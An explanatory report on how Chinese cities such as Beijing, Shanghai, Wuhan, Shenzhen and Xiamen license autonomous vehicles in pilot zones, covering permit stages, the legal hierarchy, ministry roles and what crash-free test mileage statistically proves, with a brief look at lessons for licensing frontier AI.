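# China's city pilot zones for autonomous vehicles as a model for testing and licensing AI

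## What a Chinese autonomous-vehicle pilot zone is

A Chinese autonomous-vehicle pilot zone is an area where a city lets self-driving vehicles use public roads under special permits and conditions. Official names vary, and Beijing alone has a "demonstration zone" and a "policy pilot zone". Companies first test their cars, then carry people or goods on a trial basis, and in some cities later charge fares. Officials can widen a permit as a company gathers experience and withdraw it after an incident. By September 2022, China had issued more than 1,600 licences for testing and demonstration and had opened 8,500 kilometres of road to test cars, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

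A paid robotaxi ride in Shanghai requires several permissions. A robotaxi is a taxi that a Level 4 automated system drives, with or without a person on board to supervise. Under measures in force since 30 October 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) must first list the car model in its national catalogue of road vehicles. The car needs registration papers, and the operator needs a road-transport qualification and an operating permit for the vehicle. The car may drive itself only on roads, in areas and at times that a joint working group of three city departments has confirmed, and it must send data to a public platform throughout. This account comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the official texts. Its compiler drafted the guide with several language models and worked with experts in China to verify it.

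The zones raise two questions beyond transport. The first is what they suggest about licensing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There is no public sign that any Chinese authority has used the zones as a template for such models, so any parallel is an inference. The second is whether rivalry between cities lowers safety, since cities want the same companies and may offer easier terms to attract them. In 2021, Beijing officials wrote in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's explanation of the policy pilot zone that competition in the industry, at home and abroad, centred mainly on innovation in regulation.

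### Levels, operating conditions and safety officers

China's national classification sorts driving automation into numbered levels. Zhang, Zhu and Xu, lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* that up to Level 2 the system only assists a driver. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures within set conditions. It may still ask for help, but the people in the car can ignore the request, in which case the car must make itself safe, for instance by pulling over.

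Both levels apply only within the system's operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances engineers designed it for. A car can therefore be Level 4 on one street and not on the next. The fullest definition in a recent city text comes from Xiamen, a port city in the south-east. The draft *Implementing Rules for Road Testing, Demonstration Application and Demonstration Operation* (2026) from its Bureau of Industry and Information Technology covers road edges and surfaces, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to the road, other road users, the natural environment, any network connection or digital map the car relies on, and the state of the vehicle and the people inside. Applicants would have to show how their system's conditions match the traffic on the roads they ask to use.

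The safety officer supervises a test car, on board or remotely. Xiamen's draft requires the officer to be in the car and to have at least three years' driving experience, no record of drink-driving, and at least 50 hours of training by the company. Shanghai and parts of Shenzhen also accept remote officers for some cars.

### What sets a pilot zone apart

A pilot zone's roads carry ordinary traffic, including people who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a closed test track has a physical boundary. By January 2021, 22 cities had built 30 closed sites, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service. Cars normally go on the track first. In Xiamen, each car would need more than 200 kilometres of reliability driving on a track before it could start on public roads.

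A pilot-zone permit depends on an official's judgement of whether software can drive. An ordinary taxi licence deals with the business of carrying passengers and requires no such judgement. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the October 2026 draft of Shanghai's new taxi ordinance kept the usual operator permit, driver qualification and vehicle certificate. The city's legislature adopted the ordinance in November.

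Every mass-produced vehicle needs national product approval from MIIT before it goes on public roads, Zhang and colleagues write, and local pilot rules have been the main way for Level 3 and Level 4 cars to get around this requirement. Under the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's draft rules, for example, a domestic car that is missing from MIIT's catalogue can still qualify with a factory certificate and an inspection report. The car must never have had an ordinary registration, and its temporary plates restrict it to particular roads.

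City pilot zones are easily confused with a national pilot that also confines cars to limited parts of a city. In the national pilot, four ministries choose models that manufacturers could mass-produce, grant them market access and try them on designated roads, as SHINE reported in *China to trial market access of intelligent connected vehicles*. A city that admits test cars to a district does not approve the model for sale. The ministries also examine the manufacturer as well as the car. MIIT's *Implementation Guide for the Access and Road-Use Pilot* requires a manufacturer to have its own design organisation and full-time teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates.

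A pilot zone is most like a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials relax some ordinary rules for a limited time, place or group of users. Xiamen, for example, would exempt a car from individual inspection items that it cannot meet because of its automation, provided the company proves that the car is no less safe. Permission would normally last at most 18 months. But the company is still subject to traffic law and liability for crashes. A zone can also lead to a lasting paid service, which a sandbox need not do.

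### Who decides what

Three ministries regulate autonomous vehicles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicles may be produced and sold. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is responsible for road use, including plates, traffic offences and crashes. The Ministry of Transport regulates paid transport. In August 2022 it released guidelines encouraging taxi fleets to use self-driving cars under certain conditions.

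Each ministry has a counterpart in city government, and the counterparts act through a joint working group. Shanghai's division of labour is typical. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's consultation draft of the 2026 measures, that commission leads the group, the transport commission handles road transport and the opening of roads, and the police issue plates and enforce traffic safety. The lead agency also writes the industry's development plan, so it helps both to promote the industry and to supervise it. This overlap is relevant to the worry about rivalry between cities.

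Other cities divide responsibility differently. In Beijing, the Municipal Commission of Transport's 2020 *Implementing Rules for Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* put the commission in charge, and the working group confirmed applications in the minutes of its meetings. The Shenzhen Municipal Transport Bureau's draft revision of its testing rules adds the development and reform commission, the city's economic planning body, to the usual three departments.

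Much of the technical work happens outside these departments. Beijing's group authorised an outside body to receive applications, organise expert reviews, collect data and supervise the tests day to day. In Xiamen, the city's product-quality inspection institute would house the expert committee's secretariat and would also be one of the institutions allowed to test the cars.

City departments cannot take over the ministries' powers. Xiamen's industry bureau checks whether a car is in MIIT's catalogue; it cannot add one.

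### Why a city cannot set national law aside

Chinese legal instruments are ranked, and their ranking limits what a city can do for a company it wants to host. The table lists the relevant instruments from highest to lowest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Road Traffic Safety Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Map Management Regulations |
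| Local regulation | People's congress of a province or authorised city, or its standing committee | Beijing Autonomous Vehicles Regulations |
| Local government rule | Provincial or city government | Shanghai's 2021 testing measures |
| Administrative document | Ministry, city department or district | Shanghai's October 2026 implementing measures |

A local regulation must conform to all higher-ranking law. An administrative document has even less legal force. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that its issuer generally cannot use it to create a licence or a penalty. Shenzhen has more freedom than most cities because it is a special economic zone, one of the areas that China set apart for economic experiments. National law lets its legislature adapt specified national provisions within the zone. Shanghai's Pudong district has its own regulation for driverless cars. Shanghai People's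 Congress (2022) tied it to the "basic principles" of national laws and administrative rules, which seems less strict than requiring it to conform to every article.

Technical standards form a separate system. A mandatory national standard, marked GB, binds anyone who makes or sells the product it covers. Standards marked GB/T are recommendations, and those marked GB/Z are guidance. A city can have local standards, marked DB, but these are also recommendations and may not set lower requirements than a mandatory national standard. A non-mandatory standard can still become binding if a permit or regulation requires companies to follow it.

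The Road Traffic Safety Law still assumes a human driver, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and cities cannot change it. A draft revision of August 2026 would add a chapter on automated driving. Cities have so far relied on existing law. Under the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology draft, the police issue temporary plates under the national registration rules and penalise the human driver for traffic offences as usual. The company submits a "safety self-declaration", which the working group confirms. The term may reflect the city's lack of power to create a new licence, though this is an inference from the wording. In practice the declaration works much like a licence, because a company needs it to get plates and a car cannot be tested without them. Any later national or provincial policy that conflicts with the draft takes precedence.

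### The 2021 national trial rules

City rules build on a national text, the *Rules for Road Test and Demonstration Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles (Trial)*, or MIIT document 2021 No. 97. ("Intelligent connected vehicle" is the official Chinese term for these cars.) MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport published the rules on 27 July 2021, effective 1 September, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

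The rules cover road tests, in which a company tries out its automated driving functions on designated stretches of public road, and demonstration applications, in which its cars carry people or goods on such roads as a trial. The applicant must be a legal entity registered in China, although a foreign manufacturer without such an entity may have its Chinese distributor apply. Before a company applies for a road test, an accredited third-party institution must test the car's automated driving.

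The 2021 rules replaced rules from April 2018 that dealt with road testing. Under the earlier rules, test cars drove more than two million kilometres on over 400 test plates, according to MIIT's drafting note to the 2021 rules. By then, more than 26 provinces and cities had written their own detailed rules, and nine places, including Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen, had begun demonstration applications, so the ministries were partly catching up with what cities were already doing.

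They also left the cities a good deal to decide. MIIT's consultation draft of the 2021 rules lets provincial and city authorities write implementing rules to suit local circumstances. Xiamen's draft is one such set, and it follows a car through the whole sequence:

1. The car passes its tests on a closed site. If a company applies for several cars, testers pick at least a tenth of them at random.
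2. The company submits its declaration, a test plan that a third party has reviewed, and proof of at least five million yuan of accident cover per car. Road testing can then begin, without passengers.
3. After 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the roads in question, with no traffic offence and no crash for which the car's side bears responsibility, the company can apply to carry people or goods.
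4. A trial transport service, or demonstration operation, may follow, but only on roads where the car has completed its demonstration application.

The 1,000-kilometre threshold in the third step also appears in the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Implementing Rules for Road Testing and Application* (2022). It is low, since a busy taxi covers that distance in days. Driving that far can expose a car that copes badly with local streets, but it reveals almost nothing about rare, severe failures. The fourth step is not one of the two activities that the national rules define, so Xiamen would add it locally, as Shanghai did in 2021.

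Xiamen's working group would also end a car's trial early if the car no longer matched its declaration, ran a red light, drove against the traffic, or was at fault in a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. The group could stop a trial, too, if it judged that the activity posed a major safety risk.

### The four cities

In 2017, Beijing issued what its officials call the country's first road-test rules. Ding reported in *Beijing Eyes Commercialization of Self-Driving Technology with Demonstration Zone Plan* (2020) that in September 2020 the city announced a demonstration zone for Level 4 cars and approved a robotaxi service by the technology company Baidu with 100 pick-up and drop-off points. The policy pilot zone followed in April 2021. The plan for the zone by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology covers 225 square kilometres of the southern suburb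 of Yizhuang, Daxing airport, and about 143 kilometres of motorway and expressway.

Shanghai has several sets of rules for autonomous vehicles. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Measures for the Administration of Testing and Application* (2021) took effect in February 2022 and cover stages from road testing to full commercial operation. Pudong's regulation for cars with no driver on board took effect a year later.

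Wuhan, the largest city in central China, was among the early places to try demonstration applications. Its local regulation took effect in March 2025 and explicitly covers linking cars with roadside equipment and cloud computing. A robotaxi outage there in March 2026 has been the hardest test so far of how officials respond when a service fails.

Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong, passed China's first local legislation on autonomous vehicles in 2022. The law covered market access, registration, accidents and liability, as Cao reported in *Intelligent connected vehicles get green light to hit Shenzhen roads* (2022). The city amended it in May 2026, and some districts, such as Pingshan, now run their own detailed permit schemes.

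## Permit stages in Beijing and Shanghai

A staged permit starts narrow and widens as a company meets set conditions. Each step loosens one or more of five limits: where the cars may drive, how many there may be, who may ride in them, whether the company may charge, and how far the safety officer may be from the wheel. A city can change these limits separately. In November 2021, Beijing let two companies charge fares while safety officers still sat in the driver's seat. In 2022, it let the same companies carry passengers with the driver's seat empty, but only free of charge and in 14 cars, fewer than under the first permit.

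Officials who change one permit condition at a time can limit the harm from a failure and more easily find its cause. The separate steps also make announcements hard to interpret, because "driverless taxis approved" could mean five cars on weekday afternoons or a service across half a city.

### Road tests in Beijing

Under the Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's 2020 rules, a company began on a closed track, where the cars in its application had to cover a combined 5,000 kilometres in automated mode. Each car had to cover at least 100 kilometres, and one car at least 1,000. The safety officers, whom the rules call test drivers, needed 50 hours of practice in the car, including ten hours of taking over in dangerous situations.

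An outside body then checked the papers and inspected the cars, a panel of experts watched a demonstration, and the working group decided whether to grant approval, which lasted two years. The first batch could contain at most five cars, all of the same model with the same driving system and configuration. To apply for a larger batch, the company had to complete 5,000 kilometres on public roads and go a year without a major breach of the rules or a crash for which it was mainly responsible.

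From there the path divided. One branch led to passengers, in three stages:

- At the 20,000-kilometre threshold, the company could carry its own staff, with a safety officer and a test engineer in the car.
- At 50,000 kilometres, it could recruit volunteers from the public.
- At 100,000 kilometres, the engineer could leave if the volunteers agreed in writing. The safety officer stayed.

The other branch covered testing with nobody in the driver's seat. To enter it, a company had to complete 30,000 kilometres of road tests and pass a driverless test on the track. It could then test up to five cars with the safety officer in another seat or at a remote desk, and each officer could supervise only one car. After 40,000 kilometres of this testing, the company could ask for more cars. A company did not have to finish the passenger branch first, so it could carry volunteers in cars with a driver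 while also running driverless tests in the same month.

Crashes could block progress on both branches, but only if the car's side bore the main or full responsibility. The working group had to withdraw approval if the car's side was mainly to blame for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone or destroyed a vehicle.

The rules set minimum distances but no minimum number of months. Only kilometres driven in automated mode counted, and a company could combine the distances driven by all its cars of the same type. Five cars could therefore reach the 20,000-kilometre threshold by driving 4,000 kilometres each.

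### Fares and empty cars in Beijing

Pony.ai, a Chinese self-driving company, has gone through most of these stages in both cities. It began offering rides in Beijing in May 2020, according to China Daily's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). The 2020 rules barred companies from using test cars for paid transport, so Pony.ai could not charge for rides without a change of policy.

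In November 2021, the office that runs the demonstration zone issued new policies and authorised Pony.ai and Baidu to start a paid trial, as Xinhua's *Beijing launches first commercial trial of self-driving vehicle* (2021) reported. The two companies could use at most 100 cars, within 60 square kilometres of the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, and had to tell passengers the price in advance. Kong Lei, the office's head, said that the conditions for a paid trial had been met and that tests in the zone had covered nearly three million kilometres since April.

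The next permits let cars run without a safety officer in the driver's seat. Fan (2022), in *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits*, reported that the 14 cars would keep a supervisor in the front passenger seat and stay within the same 60 square kilometres. Baidu offered its rides from 10 am to 4 pm, outside the morning and evening rush.

In 2023 Baidu and Pony.ai each received permission to carry passengers in ten cars without a supervisor on board, still within the 60 square kilometres. Each company had first tested ten cars with nobody on board for three months. Beijing E-Town (2023), the development area's news site, described the tests as safe and stable, including in snow and sandstorms, but published no figures for crashes or interventions. In August 2023 Beijing approved fully autonomous rides by Pony.ai. China Daily lists these rides among the country's first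 driverless commercial services.

Across the first three of these permits, the driver's position changed most. Officials kept the area the same and cut the fleet from a limit of 100 cars to 14, before it rose to 20. The mileage thresholds in the 2020 rules do not necessarily apply to these later permits, which the zone's office issued under its own policies.

### What the 2025 regulations changed

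The Beijing Autonomous Vehicles Regulations, in force since 1 April 2025, put the demonstration zone's practice into local law. Officials wrote in an explanatory note to the draft that the law would consolidate the zone's mature experience and core institutions. The regulations set out four steps: road test, demonstration application, safety assessment and "road-application pilot", in which a company runs a transport service.

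The safety assessment comes between trial rides and a regular service. A company that has finished its demonstration application can ask the city's economy and information technology bureau to assess its cars. The bureau can convene experts jointly with the transport and police departments, or rely on an approved testing institution. If the cars pass, the company can apply for autonomous-vehicle plates and then ask the transport department for permission to run a pilot. The company must show, among other things, that it can operate the service, pay for harm it causes and handle an emergency. Its plan must give the area, the routes and the number of cars.

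In 2020 the transport commission led the working group, but under the new law the economy bureau manages road tests and demonstration applications while also promoting the industry. The transport department still controls pilots, and it works with the other departments to set the total number of vehicles for each use, such as taxis or deliveries. The city government approves the roads and areas. The economy bureau may shorten its procedure for a company that has already tested in another city.

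Because the regulations are local legislation, they can carry penalties. A company that runs a pilot without permission must stop and hand over its illegal earnings, and may have to pay a fine of 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is small for a company with a large fleet, so losing permission to operate is probably the stronger deterrent.

The regulations set no mileage thresholds and leave such details to the departments. The city's measures of October 2025 require tests with a safety officer before driverless ones, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The regulations admit private cars by a different route, which covers models in the national catalogue. Beijing issued its first Level 3 plates in December 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025).

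The demonstration zone has grown tenfold since the first paid trial. Hao (2025), in *City drives forward development of autonomous vehicle technology*, reported that it covered 600 square kilometres across three districts, and that 35 companies had driven more than 38 million kilometres there. In late 2020, 14 companies had 87 licensed cars, according to China Daily's *Beijing's self-driving vehicle road test mileage tops 2m km*. The 600 square kilometres is the area the city has fitted with roadside equipment such as sensors and communications, but a company's permit can cover much less. In October 2024 an official announced plans to extend the zone to about 3,000 square kilometres.

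### Shanghai's two ladders

Companies in Shanghai go through much the same stages twice, first with a safety officer in the car and then without. Ge Lei, a manager at the taxi company Dazhong, described three phases to China Daily: road tests without passengers, trial rides, and a paid pilot.

Shanghai's permit stages began in March 2018, when the city issued plates for tests on 5.6 kilometres of road. The first licences to carry people or goods on a trial basis followed in 2019, according to China Daily's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025). In its 2021 measures on testing and application, the city gave the stages their present names: road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation and commercial operation. The first taxis entered demonstration operation in 2023, with safety officers on board.

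In the second sequence of permits, four companies received the first licences to carry passengers in driverless cars in July 2024, within designated areas. On 26 July 2025 eight companies received permits for demonstration operation. China Daily calls these Shanghai's first such permits, although it also dates the first licences for the same stage to 2023. Xinmin (2025), a Shanghai newspaper, reports that the 2025 permits were for cars with an empty driver's seat, which resolves the contradiction.

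Shanghai requires a self-driving company to work with a traditional taxi operator, so the eight recipients included both taxi companies and technology firms, and there were fewer services than permits. China Daily describes four modest services that began in August 2025. Dazhong and Baidu started with five cars, which ran on weekdays from 9 am to 6 pm in about 25 square kilometres of Pudong and stopped only at about 70 designated points. Pony.ai and the taxi company Jin Jiang ran their service on weekdays until 9:30 pm. One of their first passengers paid 21 yuan for 5.8 kilometres.

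Pony.ai opened its Shanghai service in July 2021 and took about four years to get from its first rides there to driverless paid ones, compared with a little over three in Beijing. The company may have put its cars and engineers into Beijing first, so the gap does not show that Shanghai was stricter.

### Pudong's conditions for an empty car

Most of the new services operate in Pudong, the district with its own regulation for cars that have no driver or safety officer on board. The Shanghai People's Congress set the order of the stages in that regulation. A car must complete road tests with a driver, then tests without one, then trial rides, before the company can offer a paid service. Cars must start on low-risk roads before moving to high-risk ones.

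Every step has the same four conditions. The car must have driven a required distance or time, committed no traffic violations, caused no accidents, and needed human intervention less often than a set rate. The regulation lets officials set the numbers. The limit on interventions matters because a car could meet the other conditions even if its safety officer had to intervene repeatedly.

During road tests, the car may carry only people connected with the test and weights that stand in for freight. In demonstration application, it may take passengers, whom the company must warn of the risks. In demonstration operation, the company may charge if it keeps to fairly fixed areas and hours and either has a road-transport qualification or works with a partner that has one. Companies work with taxi firms to meet the qualification requirement.

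Commercial operation, the last stage, requires a car with national market access or an equivalent product approval.

Once a company meets the conditions for a stage, it can apply for a batch of cars of the same model. A testing institution checks a random sample, so the fleet can grow faster than if every car were tested. The company must report any software upgrade that may affect how the car performs, and must submit a new safety declaration if the upgrade significantly affects safety.

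### The measures of October 2026

Shanghai's citywide measures, in force since 30 October 2026, also limit the final stage, commercial service, to cars in MIIT's catalogue (Article 14). According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 15 requires companies to stay on confirmed roads, send data, and dispatch staff within 15 minutes when a test car with no safety officer on board is stranded. Article 20 allows at most three cars per remote safety officer, and Article 25 requires a halt after serious crashes.

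The rules on software updates become stricter at later permit stages. During road tests and demonstration application, a company can use a simpler procedure for a minor update that adds no automated function and does not change the operating conditions. During demonstration operation, it needs the working group's approval before any software update. This gives officials more control over the software in cars that carry paying passengers, but it could delay an urgent fix.

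Companies must report twice a year during road tests and every quarter afterwards. They can extend a confirmed declaration, generally by up to 18 months at a time.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's consultation draft describes more fully the evidence officials wanted at each step, although the final text may differ. Before removing the safety officer, a company would have to test the car empty on a closed site and test it on real roads with an officer in the driver's seat. For demonstration application, the car would have to meet the technical requirements for national product approval, and the company would have to assess the risks of any AI in the driving system.

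To move up a stage, the company would also need a technical body to report on the data its cars had sent in. The report would cover how many kinds of traffic situation the cars had encountered, how safely they drove on roads of different risk levels, and how reliable the system was. This test is broader than Beijing's 2020 distance requirements, but it relies more on the judgement of whoever writes the report.

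The draft would also let the working group end a trial that a company had let stall without good reason. This would put some pressure on companies to use their permits, which fits the lead agency's second job of developing the industry.

The city's new taxi ordinance, which the legislature adopted on 20 November 2026, is unlikely to replace this system. Under Article 41 of the October draft, the city would only promote the safe and orderly use of automated driving in taxis "in accordance with law", with guidance from the transport and police departments. The official announcement of 21 November confirmed the vote but did not include the provisions, so it does not show whether the final ordinance kept that article. A Shanghai broadcaster has reported that the ordinance will take effect on 20 December.

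By the end of 2025, Shanghai had opened 5,238.82 kilometres of test roads, covering about a third of its area, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). The city had therefore already met the target in its January 2026 action plan of more than 5,000 kilometres by 2027. The plan also set a target of more than six million passenger trips in Level 4 vehicles, which is a better measure of whether services are growing. However, Shine's *Level 3 autonomous driving highlighted* (2026) reported that early in 2026 deputies to the city's legislature warned that a shortage of cars in operation and limited testing zones were holding the industry back.

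The table compares the permit stages in Beijing and Shanghai. The permits are listed from least to most permissive, but a city need not grant them strictly in this order.

| Step | Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | 5,000 km across the batch (2020 rules) | Tests of specified driving tasks (2026 draft) |
| Road test | At most five cars at first | First plates in 2018, on 5.6 km of road |
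| Passengers, safety officer at the wheel | Staff at 20,000 km, public at 50,000 km (2020 rules) | First licences in 2019 |
| Fares, safety officer on board | November 2021: at most 100 cars, 60 sq km | 2023, in Jiading district |
| Passengers, driver's seat empty | 2022: 14 cars, supervisor in front passenger seat, free rides | July 2024: four companies |
| Passengers, nobody supervising on board | 2023: ten cars each for two companies | August 2025: Dazhong and Baidu, five cars |
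| Driverless paid service | August 2023: Pony.ai | July 2025: permits for eight companies |
| Regular service under current rules | Safety assessment, then a pilot permit from the transport department | MIIT listing, registration, transport qualification and vehicle permit |

### What test mileage proves

Distance driven without a serious crash is the easiest evidence to collect and to write into a rule. How much it proves depends on how rare such crashes are. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of none in *n* kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one.

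By this measure, Beijing's 2020 thresholds were useful for ordinary crashes, because they could exclude a system that drove plainly badly. A fleet that drove 20,000 kilometres without an at-fault crash probably had a rate below one per 6,700 kilometres, and one that drove 100,000 kilometres probably had a rate below one per 33,000. Some newer rules require more driving. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, requires 200,000 kilometres of road tests and 100,000 kilometres of demonstration application before a company can run a paid service with no one in the driver's seat.

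Fatal crashes are much rarer, and even Beijing's total distance is small for estimating their rate. By October 2024 the demonstration zone had licensed 33 companies and nearly 900 vehicles, which had driven more than 32 million kilometres, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Plans to Vastly Expand Autonomous Driving Test Area* (2024). Xinhua gave no crash record. If there were no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound would be 3 divided by 32 million, or about 9.4 fatal crashes per 100 million kilometres.

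Whether that is reassuring depends on how often human drivers have fatal crashes on the same kinds of road. A national average would be a poor guide, because it includes motorways, country roads and lorries. If the human rate were one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a figure chosen only for illustration, the bound would be more than nine times that rate, and lowering it to match would take 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. If the human rate were five times as high, it would still take 60 million, nearly twice what the zone had recorded.

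A record without fatal crashes would also do little to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. On the same assumption, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 73% chance of completing 32 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and a fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 20% chance.

Even the bound of 9.4 fatal crashes per 100 million kilometres applies only to the average across all vehicles in the total. If each company had driven an equal share of the 32 million kilometres, about 970,000, the bound for one company would be roughly 310. The real distances are unlikely to be equal. If a few large companies drove most of the total, their record would be almost no evidence of how safe a small newcomer's cars are. The total also includes delivery and patrol vehicles, whose risks differ from those of a taxi.

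Software updates divide the evidence further. If a company's 970,000 kilometres were spread evenly over ten versions, the latest would have 97,000, and the bound based on those alone would be about 3,100 per 100 million kilometres. This overstates the problem, because successive versions share most of their code and engineers can rerun old tests on a new one. But an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. Beijing's 2020 rules addressed this risk by requiring a company to stop testing after a major upgrade, return the plates of the affected cars and apply again.

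When a safety officer is ready to take over, kilometres driven without a crash are evidence about the officer and the system together, but the next permit may remove the officer. The record also reflects the particular roads and hours of the tests. A spotless record in Yizhuang between 10 am and 4 pm is weak support for letting the same car into a crowded district at night.

Pudong's limit on interventions and the data reports in Shanghai's draft partly address these objections. Interventions and near-collisions are far more common than deaths, so a company can gather useful data on a single software version within weeks. These figures are also easier to influence, because the company trains its own safety officers, and officers who wait longer before taking over will produce a lower intervention rate with the same software.

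## How Wuhan and Shenzhen admit driverless cars

Wuhan let Baidu run hundreds of driverless cars across a large part of the city before the municipal regulation on such cars took effect. A fleet that large produces driving experience quickly. Shenzhen, by contrast, passed a law in 2022 and amended it in May 2026 to let Level 4 cars operate without a driver. The change gives companies more legal certainty, but they can make use of it only once city departments have written the detailed rules.

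### Wuhan's large fleet

Wuhan had begun demonstration applications before the 2021 national rules. A city standard for intelligent roads took effect in May 2022. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the standard covers how to grade a road's safety risk and what a road needs before the city opens it to test cars. Opening a road does not by itself allow any company to carry passengers there.

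By October 2024, Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, Apollo Go, had more than 400 fully driverless cars and served an area of more than 3,000 square kilometres, according to Xinhua's *China's burgeoning autonomous driving industry fuels robotaxi use, development* (2025). Baidu's 2023 Beijing permit for operating without a supervisor on board had covered only ten cars.

Wuhan's robotaxis were thinly spread, at about one per 7.5 square kilometres, compared with one for every five square kilometres in the small service that Dazhong and Baidu started in Pudong in August 2025. Because robotaxis gather where people want rides, parts of Wuhan's service area probably had few or no cars at any given moment.

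Even so, Wuhan had a large share of the country's driverless cars. In a drafting note to its new testing rules, the Shenzhen Municipal Transport Bureau put the national total for 2024 at more than 710 licences for fully driverless cars and about 9,800 kilometres of road open to them. If each of the Wuhan cars held one licence, the city had more than half of those licences. The Wuhan fleet figure dates from 17 months before the March 2026 outage, so it is a poor guide to how many cars were running by then.

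The main argument for a fleet of this size is that it gathers evidence about rare crashes much faster than a small one. If each of 400 cars drove 200 kilometres a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fleet would cover 32 million kilometres in 400 days, while ten cars would need about 44 years. All the companies in Beijing's demonstration zone had together driven that distance by October 2024, but the fleet's kilometres would all test one company's system.

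The argument against it is that other road users bear the risk while the evidence comes in. Cars that share software and a control centre can also fail together, as Wuhan's outage showed, and a trial with five or ten cars reveals little about that risk.

Wuhan also has extensive test facilities, mainly in its Economic and Technological Development Zone. China Daily's *WEDZ pioneers smart vehicles, intelligent infrastructure* (2025) reports that the national test zone there has the country's largest area in which cars and roadside equipment communicate over 5G, though the public can't necessarily hail a robotaxi throughout that area. In April 2025 a testing service opened in the zone with a simulation laboratory, a closed track and a database of open-road tests, according to China Daily's *WEDZ unveils intelligent connected vehicle testing platform* (2025).

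### Wuhan's regulation

Wuhan's legislature adopted its regulation on 28 August 2024, and Hubei province's legislature gave the required approval on 29 November. *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?* (Zhai, 2025) reports that Wuhan announced the approval on 30 December, a day before Beijing passed its own law. The regulation took effect on 1 March 2025, six months after the city's vote and at least four months after Apollo Go's fleet passed 400 cars.

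The regulation's full title refers to "promoting the development" of intelligent connected vehicles. According to Amara's *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*, the regulation's measures cover innovation, infrastructure and wider use of the technology. As an ordinary local regulation, it must conform to national law, so it could support Baidu's expansion but could not exempt the cars from national vehicle approval rules.

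### Why Shenzhen can depart from national law

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that China's Legislation Law lets Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, adapt specified provisions of national laws and administrative regulations. Wuhan lacks this power. The first article of Shenzhen's amended regulation accordingly bases the regulation on the "basic principles" of those national rules and on the zone's own circumstances. The power lets China try a rule in one place before deciding whether to adopt it more widely.

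Shenzhen has used this freedom to let itself approve car models that are missing from MIIT's national catalogue, whereas Xiamen's officials can only check whether a model is listed. Shenzhen can also allow a car to operate without a driver, although the national Road Traffic Safety Law still assumes that there is one.

Shenzhen's approval of a car model applies only within Shenzhen's zone. It gives no right to sell or register the model in Wuhan or Beijing, so it has limited value to a manufacturer that wants a national market.

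### Three permissions for regular use

Article 5 of Shenzhen's regulation sets out three permissions. A manufacturer can sell a model once it is in the national or Shenzhen catalogue and has market-access approval. The owner can drive the car on public roads once the traffic police have registered it. A company can use it for paid transport once the transport department approves.

Article 20 puts the city's industry and information technology bureau in charge of the Shenzhen catalogue. The manufacturer sends the bureau its documents for review, then has the car tested at an institution the bureau recognises. If the car meets Shenzhen's local standards, the bureau lists it. The bureau can limit where and for what purposes a listed model may operate.

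Local standards are normally only recommendations, but a manufacturer must meet them to get into the city's catalogue. Part 1 of Shenzhen's standard for driving systems, issued in August 2023, covers motorways and expressways. Robotaxis do much of their driving on ordinary streets, so that part alone would be a weak basis for approving one.

Article 27 requires a listed car to be registered with the police before it goes on the road. The manufacturer or seller must first connect the car to the government's supervision platform, and the applicant must show that it is insured. The police's measures for registering Level 3 and Level 4 cars took effect on 1 March 2026, more than three and a half years after the regulation did. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, these measures bar registered cars from carrying schoolchildren on a school-bus service or transporting hazardous materials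 while the automated system is on, unless another law or regulation allows it.

For paid transport, Article 39 requires a business permit for the operator and a transport certificate for each car. The transport department must write the conditions for both. A company that buys a listed and registered Level 4 car therefore still needs the department's approval to run it as a taxi.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

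The largest change is to the driver requirement. Article 34 of the 2022 text, available in English in Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024), required Level 3 and Level 4 cars to have a driver. Only fully automated cars, defined as able to handle all kinds of roads, could operate without one. Robotaxis did not qualify because they work within set conditions.

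The 2022 text also defined Level 4 as requiring the driver to take over immediately if the system signaled for help, which the national classification does not require at that level. The amendment replaced the city's definitions with the national ones.

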